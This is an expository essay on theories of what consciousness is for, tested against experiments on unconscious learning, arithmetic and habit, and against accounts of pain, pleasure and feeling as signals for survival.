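*Septohippocampal comparator* (1995), a commentary on Gray's work, suggests that the comparator strengthens the brain's representations of new things, which helps them become conscious. On this view, the comparator explains why we notice surprises but isn't the source of conscious experience. Another commentary, *Reticular-thalamic activation of the cortex generates conscious contents* (1995), accepts that Gray has identified an important contributing system but argues that his model can't explain how the brain generates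 conscious contents. Patients with severe damage to both hippocampi seem to support these criticisms, because they can't form lasting memories of events but can still say what is in front of them.

### Imagining the road to the shop

The driver can't see the shop from the junction, so choosing the left turn for a good reason requires a mental representation of it. In *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019) propose that consciousness is for producing such representations. They use the term "information generation" for using an internal model of the world to produce representations that need not match what the senses are receiving.

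They explain its advantages with a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. A model-free learner discovers by trial and error which action works best in each situation, but doesn't learn how the situations are connected. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to, so it can predict the result of a sequence of actions before taking them. In a maze, for example, it can use something like a map to plan a route to a new goal without trying the dead ends first.

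The driver's habit of going straight on at this junction, which has always led home, resembles model-free learning. To reach the shop, the driver uses a model of the town to imagine turning left and following the side road, and perhaps compares this with carrying on to the next roundabout. The driver can then reject a bad route without driving down it. Kanai and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian creatures, which learn only from what has happened to them, and Popperian creatures, which can test actions in imagination. They think consciousness appeared in evolution with the Popperian creatures.

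Their theory also covers ordinary perception. The model that generates the imagined shop also generates the driver's experience of the junction, but in far more detail because it uses information from the eyes. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this is why seeing is more vivid than imagining, and that the difference in vividness helps us tell the two apart.

Kanai and colleagues offer a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, generating and maintaining such representations is a function of consciousness, so people should need consciousness for tasks that depend on them. In the strong version, anything that can generate such representations is conscious, and Kanai and colleagues accept that this might include quite simple artificial networks. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, a reply to their article, points out that many people would find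 it too broad to count any representation of an actual or possible situation as information generation. It notes that Kanai and colleagues have something more specific in mind. But Kanai and colleagues admit they do not yet have a formal definition, and without one it's hard to say which systems the strong version covers.

### Where the predictions differ

All these theories can explain why the driver forgets about the milk and goes home. The thought of milk was not in the workspace, or it was not in the input to the flexible response mechanism, or the driver didn't imagine the route in time. Gray can add that the driver will notice the mistake later. To test the theories against one another, we need cases where their predictions differ.

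One such case is a new problem that involves no delay. Suppose two road signs are in view together, and a driver has to combine them in a way no driver has had to before. Global workspace theory predicts that a driver who is unaware of one sign won't combine them, even if the brain has registered both. Kanai and colleagues' prediction is less clear, because everything the driver needs is in view. If a driver did combine the signs without being aware of both, it would therefore be a greater problem for global workspace theory than for theirs.

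Sometimes the response is familiar but the signal has gone, as when a driver reads a sign saying to take the second exit and reaches that exit ten seconds later. Kanai and colleagues think consciousness is needed to keep such information usable, even when the task is routine. Dehaene and Naccache would agree, but someone who thinks consciousness is only for new situations would not. But Kanai and colleagues also cite studies that report working memory without awareness. If those studies are right, keeping information for a few seconds doesn't by itself require consciousness, and the theory has to rely on what people do with the information, such as planning.

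Planning at home is the hardest case for Gray's theory to explain. Someone planning tomorrow's route at the kitchen table may be vividly conscious of the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Gray could say that imagined routes produce imagined errors, but that would bring his theory much closer to that of Kanai and colleagues.

Earl's theory is hard to distinguish from global workspace theory. In both, behaviour is flexible because a small selection of information becomes available to unconscious processes, and Dehaene and Naccache agree with Earl that we are conscious only of what those processes produce. The clearest difference is that Earl treats consciousness solely as input. He says his theory would be wrong if any part of experience turned out not to be information, or if we ever experienced a mental process. It's hard to see how an experiment could establish either. A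 more practical test would be to look for unconscious information that affects a flexible decision directly. Earl allows that this might happen, but says he has found no evidence of it.

The theories also point to different parts of the brain. According to Marchetti, the biological version of global workspace theory clearly predicts that disrupting the brain's main hubs, or the signals that reverberate between them, should disrupt consciousness. If this is right, we would know what consciousness depends on, but we would still have to find out whether experience helps us find the way to the shop.

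### Why should any of it be felt?

Marchetti's main objection is that such theories explain what happens to the information but not why anyone has to feel anything. If consciousness makes information available throughout the brain, why can't the brain make it available without experience? He asks Kanai and colleagues the same question about vividness. Vivid experience may help us tell a real junction from an imagined one, but an unconscious "real" label could apparently do the same. Forti (2025), in *What is consciousness and what it is for*, objects similarly to many proposed functions of consciousness.

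Kanai and colleagues could reply that they weren't trying to answer this question. They explicitly set aside the problem of why there is experience at all, and look for abilities that people have only when they are awake and can report what they perceive. This is a reasonable way to do research, but the functions it finds may belong to access rather than to experience.

A global workspace theorist can give a bolder reply, that experiencing something just is having information about it available throughout the brain in the right way. Experience would then not be a separate ingredient whose usefulness needed explaining. Dennett would welcome this answer, but someone who shares Block's view that we can experience things without having full access to them won't accept it without further argument.

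Earl's more specific answer is that the brain uses experienced qualities, such as colours and sounds, to give the flexible response mechanism information about size, shape, location and so on. But by his own account, the unconscious system that turns the wheel also has precise information about locations, so it's unclear why the flexible response mechanism should need experience to get it. He also says that we are often conscious of our intentions without any felt quality. If so, the intention to buy milk, which matters most at the junction, may not need a felt quality to have its effect. Earl says he can't explain why experienced qualities evolved, and he allows that octopuses and their relatives might have a flexible response mechanism without consciousness, though he thinks this is unlikely.

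Gray has fewer possible replies, because he rejected the view that performing a certain function is enough to produce a certain experience. His reason was synaesthesia, in which, for example, hearing a word makes someone see a colour. The same experience of colour can therefore come from hearing or from sight, which Gray regarded as different functions. A defender could say that the colour, once experienced, does the same job whatever caused it. But since Gray rejected the view, he couldn't say that experience is nothing more than error detection. He also rejected the idea that experience and brain activity are two aspects of one thing, calling it a "pious hope". According to Philosophy Now, he admitted that it was "difficult" to reconcile a causal role for consciousness with the idea that physics is complete. Dempsey thinks Gray should have identified experiences with certain brain states,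 because they would then have whatever effects those brain states have.

In the strong version of Kanai and colleagues' hypothesis, generating information and being conscious are the same thing, so they can answer Marchetti's question as boldly as the global workspace theorist. But they must also accept that any simple network that meets their definition is conscious. The weak version avoids this consequence but leaves the question open.

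Lacalli gives another reply, based on evolution, in *The function(s) of consciousness*. He argues that consciousness lets an individual change its behaviour within its own lifetime, whereas fixed reflexes change only over generations. He concedes that unconscious mechanisms could in principle do this equally well, but thinks that since consciousness did evolve, it must have been better in some way than the available alternatives. This would explain why we have it even if we could have managed without it. However, Lacalli assumes from the start that consciousness gives animals some control over what they do, which epiphenomenalists deny.

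Marchetti's own answer is that experience gives us a sense of self and lets us know how our activities are affecting that self. The driver registers that the turning has gone by and also feels annoyed about it. This seems true, but his question applies to his theory too. Why couldn't a brain keep track of how things are going for it without feeling anything? Forti tries to avoid the problem by requiring that the function of consciousness be something no computation could do. Few of the theories discussed here could meet that requirement, and it's far from clear that anything the driver does would.

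The theorists could still make the more modest claim that human brains, as they actually work, can't use information in these flexible ways unless the person experiences it. Marchetti would want to know why, but experiments can at least test the claim. It would be weakened if people could learn new rules or override their habits using information they had not experienced.

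## What can people learn and control without awareness?

In 2013, the psychologist Ran Hassin proposed that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes perform. He called this the "Yes It Can" principle. If it is true, people don't have to be aware of information to learn new rules from it or use it to override their habits.

Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, explain why Hassin expected this. He reasoned that the brain probably carries out its basic functions without consciousness, because people can consciously process very little at a time and consciousness as we know it may have evolved fairly recently. He also reviewed many experiments that seemed to support him, but Hesselmann and Moors reply that he left out conflicting evidence and disputes about method. One of his examples was that brief exposure to a national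 flag could change people's political attitudes for up to eight months. After his review appeared, a large replication project found no such effect for an American flag that people could see but might hardly notice. Hassin and his colleagues supported the project but questioned whether it had repeated their experiment closely enough.

The flag experiments also show that "without awareness" can mean two things. A person may not experience the flag at all, or may see it without realising that it has influenced their opinions. The second case doesn't count against the claim about unfamiliar situations, because the person did experience the flag. The claim would be in doubt if people could respond flexibly to a flag they had not experienced.

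### A tone and a puff of air

If a tone repeatedly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink in response to the tone, just before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes, while in trace conditioning there is a silent gap between them.

In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire studied delay and trace conditioning in healthy people and people with amnesia. One sound came before a puff of air and another came without one, and Clark and Squire measured whether people blinked more at the sound that predicted the puff. Shanks (2016) reports in *Regressive research* that after the conditioning, participants answered 17 questions about how the sounds and the puff were related in time, and that Clark and Squire classed anyone with 12 or fewer correct answers as unaware. They concluded that people need to be aware of the relation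 for trace conditioning but not for delay conditioning.

*In the Blink of an Eye* gives the usual explanation. The cerebellum can link a tone and a puff of air that overlap, but when a silent gap separates them, something has to keep the tone in mind until the puff comes. This fits Dehaene and Naccache's view that people need the global workspace to hold on to information after a stimulus has gone. Few researchers dispute the result for trace conditioning, but Peter Lovibond and David Shanks deny that anyone has shown unconscious conditioning of either kind.

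The later evidence is mixed. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) notes that amnesic patients who are unaware of the relation learn to blink as well as other people. But people who understand the relation do better than people who don't, and telling people about it makes them blink more selectively. Understanding may improve the learning itself, or people who expect a puff may sometimes blink on purpose. It is hard to tell which, because deliberate blinks can look just like conditioned ones. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* (2023) found that people made fewer learned blinks when another task occupied their working memory, so even delay conditioning may not depend on the cerebellum alone.

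Participants in delay conditioning heard every tone and felt every puff, even if they can learn without awareness of the relation between the two. Global workspace theorists also expect automatic processes to handle responses like a blink at a fixed signal. Trace conditioning without awareness would be a greater problem for them.

### How luck can make people look unaware

Shanks thinks that many experiments of this kind, including Clark and Squire's, rest on a statistical mistake. Suppose that 100 people can each tell two faint symbols apart with a true accuracy of 55%, and each takes an awareness test with 40 trials. The average score will be 22, but about 32 of the 100 will score 20 or less by bad luck. An experimenter who classes everyone who scores 50% or less as unaware will include these 32 people, even though they see exactly as well as the other 68 and would average 22 if they took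 the test again.

Suppose seeing the symbols faintly also helps people learn which one brings a reward. The 32 "unaware" people will then learn as well as everyone else, and the experimenter will report unconscious learning.

This is called regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on one measure tend to have less extreme scores on another, because the luck that affected the first score doesn't carry over. Shanks illustrates it with 200 simulated people, each of whom has an awareness score and a performance score, such as how many milliseconds faster an unseen hint makes them respond. The awareness scores average about 0.3, where zero means no awareness, and the performance scores average about 100 milliseconds. The two are only weakly correlated (0.28). The simulated people with awareness scores of zero or less still have an average performance score of 64 milliseconds. Shanks argues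 that selecting people this way would produce such apparently strong evidence for unconscious processing for purely statistical reasons. The same thing happens if experimenters select trials rather than people.

Clark and Squire's questionnaire was short enough for luck to matter. Someone with a 75% chance of answering each of the 17 questions correctly would still score 12 or less about 43% of the time.

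Longer tests help, because with 400 trials instead of 40, only two or three of the 100 people would score 50% or less. Experimenters can also use one test to choose the people who seem unaware and a second to measure how much those people see.

Researchers can instead keep every participant and check that the whole group scores at chance. But a small experiment can easily miss a small amount of awareness. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people learned to find a target faster in displays that had appeared before. Each experiment had failed to find significant awareness of the repetitions, but the combined results showed that people were slightly aware of them.

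### Learning which action pays

A blink is a single response to a single signal. In instrumental conditioning, people learn from rewards and punishments which action to choose, which is closer to what a driver does in an unfamiliar town. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) reported that people could learn this way with symbols they had not consciously seen.

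The experimenters flashed each symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds and masked it, showing a scrambled pattern before and after it to stop people seeing it. The 20 participants then chose between a safe response, which never won or lost anything, and a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or made no difference, depending on the symbol. Since participants couldn't see the symbols, the experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition. Each of the three sessions had 120 trials and used three new symbols.

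By the end of a session, people chose correctly 63% of the time, and they won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had brought rewards, although they said they had never seen any of them before.

To test awareness, Pessiglione and colleagues showed people two masked symbols, three seconds apart, and asked whether they noticed any difference. People were right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection problem doesn't easily explain this result, because the experimenters had excluded only two people, who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. But this test may miss people who notice a small part of a symbol but can't remember it for three seconds.

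A simple model-free learning rule could reproduce people's choices. The rule raises the value of a choice when the outcome is better than expected and lowers it when the outcome is worse. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, followed the values and errors that the rule calculated. Kanai and colleagues could accept all of this, because they assign consciousness to planning with a model of the world, and nobody in the experiment had to plan. Pessiglione and colleagues also point out that people would have learned the task in only one or two trials if the symbols had been visible. So even if people did learn without awareness, they learned much less than they could have with it.

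Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from unseen symbols, but only when people attended to where the symbol appeared. Later experiments have mostly found no such learning. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, tried a more sensitive version of Pessiglione's masking task. In a second experiment they used continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness, often for several seconds. This allowed the symbol, the action and the reward to overlap in time, which should have made learning easier. People learned in neither experiment, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the results fit learning and no learning, favoured no learning.

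Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then tried to repeat the original experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance (*Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*). FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

People might learn something about an unseen symbol without being able to act on it. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of such learning in the heartbeat, which normally slows more after a loss than after a win. They recruited 40 people and asked them after every trial whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. They counted a correct answer with any confidence, even a hunch, as awareness. People's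 hearts slowed after losses when they had been aware of the symbol. On the other trials, for which the experimenters analysed 27 people, their hearts responded the same way to wins and losses.

These experiments make it doubtful that people can learn which action is rewarded from symbols they can't see. It is less clear that they fail because they lack awareness. Masking stops people from seeing a symbol by disrupting the brain's processing of it, so the brain may have too little information left to learn from. The case of the thirsty patient raised the same problem. Skora and colleagues reply that some information must get through, since people can apparently learn simple links between sights and sounds under similar masking. But choosing the right action may require more information than learning those links does.

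The experiments also provide little evidence about the value of feeling pleased or disappointed, because they hid only the symbols. Participants always saw whether they had won or lost, and presumably felt something about it. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites Skora's experiments in arguing that pleasant and unpleasant feelings help us learn.

### Habits and stop signals

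People may need awareness both to learn a response and to produce it afterwards. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested this with 38 people. In one part of the experiment, participants spent 70 trials learning which of two visible symbols to approach, by pressing a key, and which to avoid. They then had 70 trials with the same symbols masked so that they couldn't see them. Their d′, a score that is zero if people are equally likely to press for either symbol, was 2.90 when the symbols were visible. It was −0.26 when they were masked, which was not reliably different from zero.

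The rule for excluding trials may have hidden a small effect. The experimenters removed a trial if the person judged the symbol's symmetry correctly with some confidence, but kept it if the person was confident and wrong. Each pair had one symmetrical symbol and one asymmetrical symbol, so someone who mistook one for the other in these trials would tend to make the wrong choice.

Seventy trials may also be too few to form a habit. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (*Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, 2025) trained people for 400 trials. Each of four symbols stood for an ice cream, and participants learned whether to take it or pass it up. By the second half of training they were right 99% of the time. The experimenters then changed which ice cream was worth collecting, so the right response stayed the same for two symbols and reversed for the other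 two. If habits were controlling people's choices, people should have done better on the symbols whose right response hadn't changed.

The results for the 75 people in the final analysis were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Right response in the test | Visible symbols | Masked symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Take, as in training | 86% | 46% |
| Take, after learning to pass | 54% | 44% |
| Pass, as in training | 86% | 56% |
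| Pass, after learning to take | 67% | 56% |

When the symbols were visible, old habits clearly interfered. When they were masked, people passed slightly more often than they took, regardless of what they had learned. The experimenters again checked awareness on every trial, and they excluded 18 people who were aware too often.

This is a problem for the view that consciousness is only for unfamiliar situations, because a practised response to a familiar symbol should then have survived the masking. However, a driver who goes straight on at a junction out of habit still sees the junction. Habits may depend on consciously perceiving their triggers, even if the response takes no thought. An hour of practice in a laboratory may also be too little to form a habit like one built over years of driving to work.

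There is better evidence that people can respond to a stop signal they haven't seen. Simon van Gaal and colleagues asked people to respond by default and to hold back if a certain signal appeared. According to Skora, Scott and Jocham, masked stop signals could activate parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with inhibition, slow people's responses and sometimes prevent them altogether. To turn left for the milk, the driver also has to hold back a habitual response.

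But van Gaal's participants already knew what the signal meant, and they saw visible versions of it in between the masked ones. They had consciously adopted a rule, and the unseen signal triggered it. The driver at the junction has no such rule. Skora and colleagues suggest that an unseen signal can cancel a response that someone is about to make but can't help them choose between two responses, which would fit both sets of results. The explanation would be stronger if people still failed to choose correctly when visible symbols were mixed in with the masked ones in Skora's task.

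### Unseen sums

Several laboratories have asked whether people can do arithmetic with numbers they can't see. An unseen digit can affect how quickly people judge a visible one. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) describes experiments in which people had to say whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered faster if a masked number shown just before it was on the same side of 5. But to do a sum, the brain has to combine numbers and produce an answer that was not on the screen.

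Asael Sklar, Hassin and colleagues reported in 2012 that people can do arithmetic without awareness. They used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =", then showed a visible number. People responded faster if that number was the answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for additions of three numbers, which is odd, since most people find addition easier. Sklar and colleagues did find an effect for additions of two numbers in a different task, but people may remember the answers to sums like 2 + 3 rather than calculate them.

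Hesselmann and Moors had a more general reason for doubt. They cite evidence that continuous flash suppression greatly reduces the response to a hidden picture in the first visual areas of the brain. If only a loose collection of lines and edges gets through, it's hard to see how people could read a sum, let alone solve it. Their later reanalysis of Sklar's data, in 2018, is one of several published challenges to the finding, and Shanks published another.

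François Ric and Dominique Muller made an even more surprising claim in 2012. They showed people a masked instruction and then two masked digits. If the instruction was to add and the digits were 2 and 3, people were quicker to respond to a visible 5 more than a second later. If the instruction was only to represent the digits, they weren't. To produce this result, people would have to do all of the following without awareness:

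1. read the instruction
2. switch to the task it called for
3. keep it in mind until the digits appeared
4. apply it to the digits
5. add them up

Global workspace theory implies that people can't take on a new task based on information they don't see, so evidence that they can would count strongly against the theory.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated the experiment with three times as many trials. Other researchers reviewed and approved their methods before they collected any data. In the first of two experiments, they adjusted the display for each person, asked about awareness on every trial, and tested afterwards whether people could identify the masked instruction and digits. They tested 269 people to get the 126 they needed, partly because they excluded 74 who did better than chance on these tests. This selection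 could have produced a false sign of unconscious arithmetic, for the reason Shanks gives, but no effect appeared. The second experiment was closer to Ric and Muller's original design and found no effect either.

People may still be able to do a single step unconsciously. In a 2009 experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene, which Tal and Mudrik mention, people could add 2 to an unseen digit or subtract 2 from it, but could not then compare the result with 5. This is roughly what we would expect from global workspace theory.

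But the result doesn't settle what happens when someone has to combine two things that are present together, like the driver with two road signs. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* argues that people can combine the meanings of two numbers without seeing either. If the claim holds up in a replication like Tal and Mudrik's, it will be a problem for the theory.

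### Seeing a little

Someone who glimpses only the curve at the top of a digit may say they didn't see the digit. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, argue that researchers have often mistaken such partial awareness for unconscious perception. They cite experiments in which people said they hadn't noticed an unexpected object but could still tell its location, colour and shape. They also report that some apparent cases of unconscious perception disappear when people can choose from several degrees of awareness instead of just "seen" and "not seen". Some researchers now make a similar argument about blindsight.

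Ric and Muller's awareness test can easily miss partial awareness. Participants had to guess which of 25 possible pairs of digits had appeared. Someone who had clearly seen one digit but missed the other would still usually get the pair wrong. Seeing that one digit would often have been enough if they had only had to choose between the right pair and a different one.

Kim and Chong think researchers have overestimated what unconscious perception can do, though they don't deny that it exists. Their criticism applies only to experiments that found an effect, since partial awareness can't explain why people failed to learn in Skora's experiments or to add in Tal and Mudrik's.

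Kim and Chong suggest that those failures may happen because the brain's representations are too weak, rather than because people need consciousness to learn and calculate. On the view they favour, the brain keeps track of how strong and reliable its own representations are, and we become conscious of something when its representation is reliable enough to use. The weak representation left by a masked symbol would then explain both why people don't learn from the symbol and why they don't experience it.

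Kim and Chong think that we rely on consciousness to decide what to attempt, so that someone who sees a cup clearly will reach for it, while someone who has only a vague impression may look again first. An epiphenomenalist could reply that the brain estimates how reliable its visual information is, and that this estimate would lead to the same decision whether or not anyone experienced it.

To test whether awareness affects learning, experimenters would have to vary awareness while keeping the strength of the representation the same. Something close to this may be possible. Kim and Chong describe an experiment in which people identified a masked shape equally well in two conditions but reported seeing it better when the mask came later. If people in a learning task with similar displays learned faster when they reported more awareness, a weak representation would be a less convincing explanation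 for failures to learn without awareness. But Kim and Chong warn that people in the two conditions may also have been aware of different things, such as the length of the gap before the mask, and that this could have affected their reports of how well they saw the shape.

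## How could feelings signal danger and opportunity?

Experimenters can hide a symbol from people who are learning which action is rewarded, but they can't hide a feeling such as disappointment in the same way. Claims about what feelings do therefore depend heavily on theories of how animals stay alive and choose between their needs.

### When sweating isn't enough

Someone who walks out into the summer sun starts to sweat, and this is usually enough to keep the body's temperature steady. Ruhr University Bochum's *The alarm theory of consciousness* uses this example to explain the theory of Newen and Montemayor. The body regulates its temperature, water and breathing through small adjustments that we needn't notice. But these adjustments are slow. If the person opens a door and steps into a room full of scorching air, their skin may burn long before sweating makes any difference. According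 to the alarm theory, this is what happens:

1. The body registers a temperature far outside the range it can tolerate.
2. The brain stops the slow adjustments and gives this one signal all the weight.
3. The person feels pain and gets out of the room.
4. The pain continues, so the person stays out, protects the burned skin and avoids such rooms in future.

The pain belongs to basic arousal, which doesn't require focused attention. Newen and Montemayor distinguish basic arousal from general alertness, the ability to concentrate on one thing among several and to switch to another. The function of general alertness is to help an animal learn more specific facts about its surroundings and find new ways to act. For example, basic arousal makes a person run from a fire, and general alertness lets them learn that a fire extinguisher can put it out.

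General alertness can also restrain the alarm. Newen and Montemayor imagine someone carrying a very hot plate who realises that dropping it could burn other people or cost them their job. They may put up with a small burn, but they will drop the plate if the pain gets bad enough.

Some of the evidence that these are two different states comes from anaesthetised macaques. When researchers stimulated a small part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, the monkeys woke up. They reacted to pain and to things they saw, but they couldn't do tasks that needed focused attention, and they lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. Newen and Montemayor also cite children born without a cerebral cortex, who seem to show comfort and distress. These cases make it plausible that basic arousal doesn't depend on the cortex. But the main evidence that the monkeys and children felt anything is how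 they reacted, and a reaction doesn't require pain, since the cook's hand reacts to the hot pan before there is any.

According to Newen and Montemayor, one function of basic arousal is to trigger survival behaviour. Pain comes too late to make the cook's hand pull away, but leaving a hot room is not a simple reflex, so pain has time to help trigger it.

### Food, shelter and the smell of a predator

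An alarm that overrides every other signal is useful in an emergency, but most choices involve several competing needs that are less urgent. In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) proposed that animals settle these conflicts by choosing whatever brings the most pleasure, minus any displeasure.

Suppose a hungry animal finds food in a place that smells faintly of a predator, and a shelter is nearby. The food is worth +6 to the animal, the smell −4, and the shelter +1. After the animal has eaten for a while, the food is worth only +3.

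| State of the animal | Feeding | Sheltering | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 | Feeds |
| Half fed | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 | Hides |

Hunger can change how an animal feels about a predator or food, even when the predator is no closer and the food has the same flavor. Cabanac coined the word "alliesthesia" for this kind of shift, in which the same stimulus is pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. Moderate heat on the skin, for example, feels pleasant to someone who is too cold and unpleasant to someone who is too hot. An animal that seeks what feels pleasant will therefore tend to do what its body needs, without knowing anything about its blood sugar or temperature.

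In both rows of the table, food is better than shelter and the smell is bad, but the animal makes different choices. To do this, it has to represent how much better the food is, not just rank things from best to worst. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) makes this part of the definition of a common currency.

Cabanac tested his idea on 12 people with a video game and a cold room. In one session they played the game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes. In another they rated their comfort while the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. In a third they played as the room got colder, and could leave whenever they liked. If people add up pleasure and displeasure, they should leave when the discomfort of the cold begins to outweigh the pleasure of the game.

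The ratings from the first two sessions closely predicted how long each person stayed in the third, with a correlation of about 0.98. People typically stayed a few minutes longer than predicted, which Cabanac attributed to the time they needed to decide. Their heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature didn't predict when they would leave.

This is good evidence for a single scale. Nobody had told the participants how to match a rating for the game with a rating for the cold, yet the two cancelled out at about the time they left. It's weaker evidence that the feelings caused the decision. The results would be the same if an unconscious valuation of the game and the cold produced both the ratings and the decision to leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out that Cabanac offers a value-based explanation of choices but doesn't show that conscious pleasure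 is involved in all of them. Cabanac himself thought that people are hardly conscious of adding up their pleasures.

Sripada defends the idea of a common currency without relying on pleasure. He defines value by its role in decisions and leaves open how it relates to feelings. One of his arguments is that it's hard to see how else a brain could manage so many trade-offs. With ten kinds of goods there are 45 pairs, and an animal without a common scale might need a separate exchange rate for each.

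Critics reply that animals can often do without such comparisons. The animal in our example might just have learned to feed when hungry and hide when half fed. Sripada answers a similar objection by suggesting that animals may use the common currency earlier, during learning, when they have to register how well each action turned out. This would fit Newen and Montemayor's view that much of the value of pain lies in what animals learn from it.

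### Wanting and curiosity

Pleasure in eating comes too late to explain why an animal went looking for food. Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the attraction of the reward and of anything that predicts it. The smell of a bakery can make someone crave bread before they have tasted any. As Berridge uses the words, neither liking nor wanting has to be conscious.

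Wanting food and liking it depend on partly different brain systems. Berridge describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre where opioids increase the pleasure of food. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains don't look for food, but when someone puts something sweet in their mouths, their faces react much as before.

This complicates Cabanac's theory. We mostly want what we like, so ratings of pleasure predict our choices well. But someone with an addiction may crave a drug they no longer enjoy much, and what they do then depends on the craving. Perhaps the +6 in our example measures how much the animal wants the food, and the pleasure of eating helps to correct that number for next time. If so, pleasure would inform the animal's later choices but wouldn't be the scale on which it makes them.

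Animals also have to find opportunities that they don't yet know about. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that a distinct emotion, which he called SEEKING, drives exploration and feels good in itself. In *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, the biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg argue that exploring evolved to feel good because it gives animals knowledge that is useful later. They point to the joy of animals released from confinement.

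Suppose our animal has now eaten its fill and the smell of the predator has gone. Food is worth nothing to it, shelter is still worth +1, and an unfamiliar burrow is worth +2, so the animal explores the burrow even though it has no present need that the burrow would satisfy. If it didn't value finding things out, it would stay in the shelter until it got hungry again, and it might then have only one place to look for food.

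Moncoucy and colleagues disagree with Jablonka and Ginsburg about where the value comes from. They think an animal learns what is worth pursuing mainly from pleasure rather than from an urge to seek. Berridge's distinction between urge and pleasure matters here because an animal could have a strong urge to explore but get little pleasure from it.

### What feelings indicate

No animal can work out how an action will affect its chances of leaving descendants. Moncoucy and colleagues first argue that feelings evolved as a rough substitute for this information, and so indicate adaptive value. Thirst, for example, indicates that something is wrong with the body and directs the animal to do something about it. But feelings can also mislead. Sweetness was a good sign of useful energy when food was scarce, but it can lead people to overeat now that sugar is everywhere.

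Second, they claim that feelings inform more complex learning and choice. Escaping something painful is fairly simple, but to avoid it next time, an animal has to recognise it, remember that it hurt and expect it to hurt again. Feelings also let an animal accept something unpleasant now for something better later, as when people exert themselves to keep warm. Moncoucy and colleagues stress that a feeling is useful only if other brain systems can respond to it, so they think feelings and these systems must have evolved together.

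In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio treats an emotion as a set of changes, mostly in the body, and a feeling as the experience of those changes. When someone meets a bear, their heart pounds and their muscles tense, and feeling afraid is largely the experience of these changes. He also thought that if a choice has turned out badly before, considering it again can bring back some of the same bodily state. This gives the person a bad feeling about the choice before they have thought through its consequences.

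Damasio and his colleagues tested this with a card game. People chose cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Before taking a card from a bad deck, healthy people began to sweat slightly, even when they couldn't yet explain what was wrong with the deck. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex didn't sweat beforehand and went on choosing the bad decks. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned people more carefully, they found that when people chose well, they usually already knew which decks were better. The sweating may therefore have reflected what people already knew. Even if the sweating did help, it is part of what Damasio calls the emotion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling made any difference.

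### Mattering to oneself

In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) proposes a different function for experience. He begins with an amoeba-like animal that wriggles one way when something good touches it and another way when something bad does. By responding differently, the animal evaluates what is happening to it, but it doesn't yet feel anything. Humphrey suggests that its descendants began to monitor the commands for these responses, and so kept a record of what was happening to them. In his account, the commands later stopped producing movements and fed back into the brain's own map of the body. This created self-sustaining loops of activity, and Humphrey thinks sensations as we know them came from these loops. He admits that the story is at best partly right.

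Humphrey is unusual in thinking that animals don't need conscious experience to deal with danger. He accepts global workspace theory as an account of intelligent choice, and thinks an animal with a workspace could weigh the food against the predator without feeling anything. On his view, sensations give an animal a self that matters to it. They also help it understand others, because it can find out what they feel by imagining itself in their place.

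### Why must the signal be felt?

A brain could assign unfelt numbers to food, shelter and the smell of a predator, and choose the action with the highest total. If any number fell below −50, the brain would interrupt whatever the animal was doing and make it run. After a burn, it would give a low number to using the injured paw until the paw healed, and a permanently low number to fire. If this brain can interrupt behavior, compare options and learn without feelings, what would it gain by having them?

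Some real animals may work a little like this. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, discuss a nematode worm that makes simple trade-offs using a mechanism that is plausibly too simple to involve experience.

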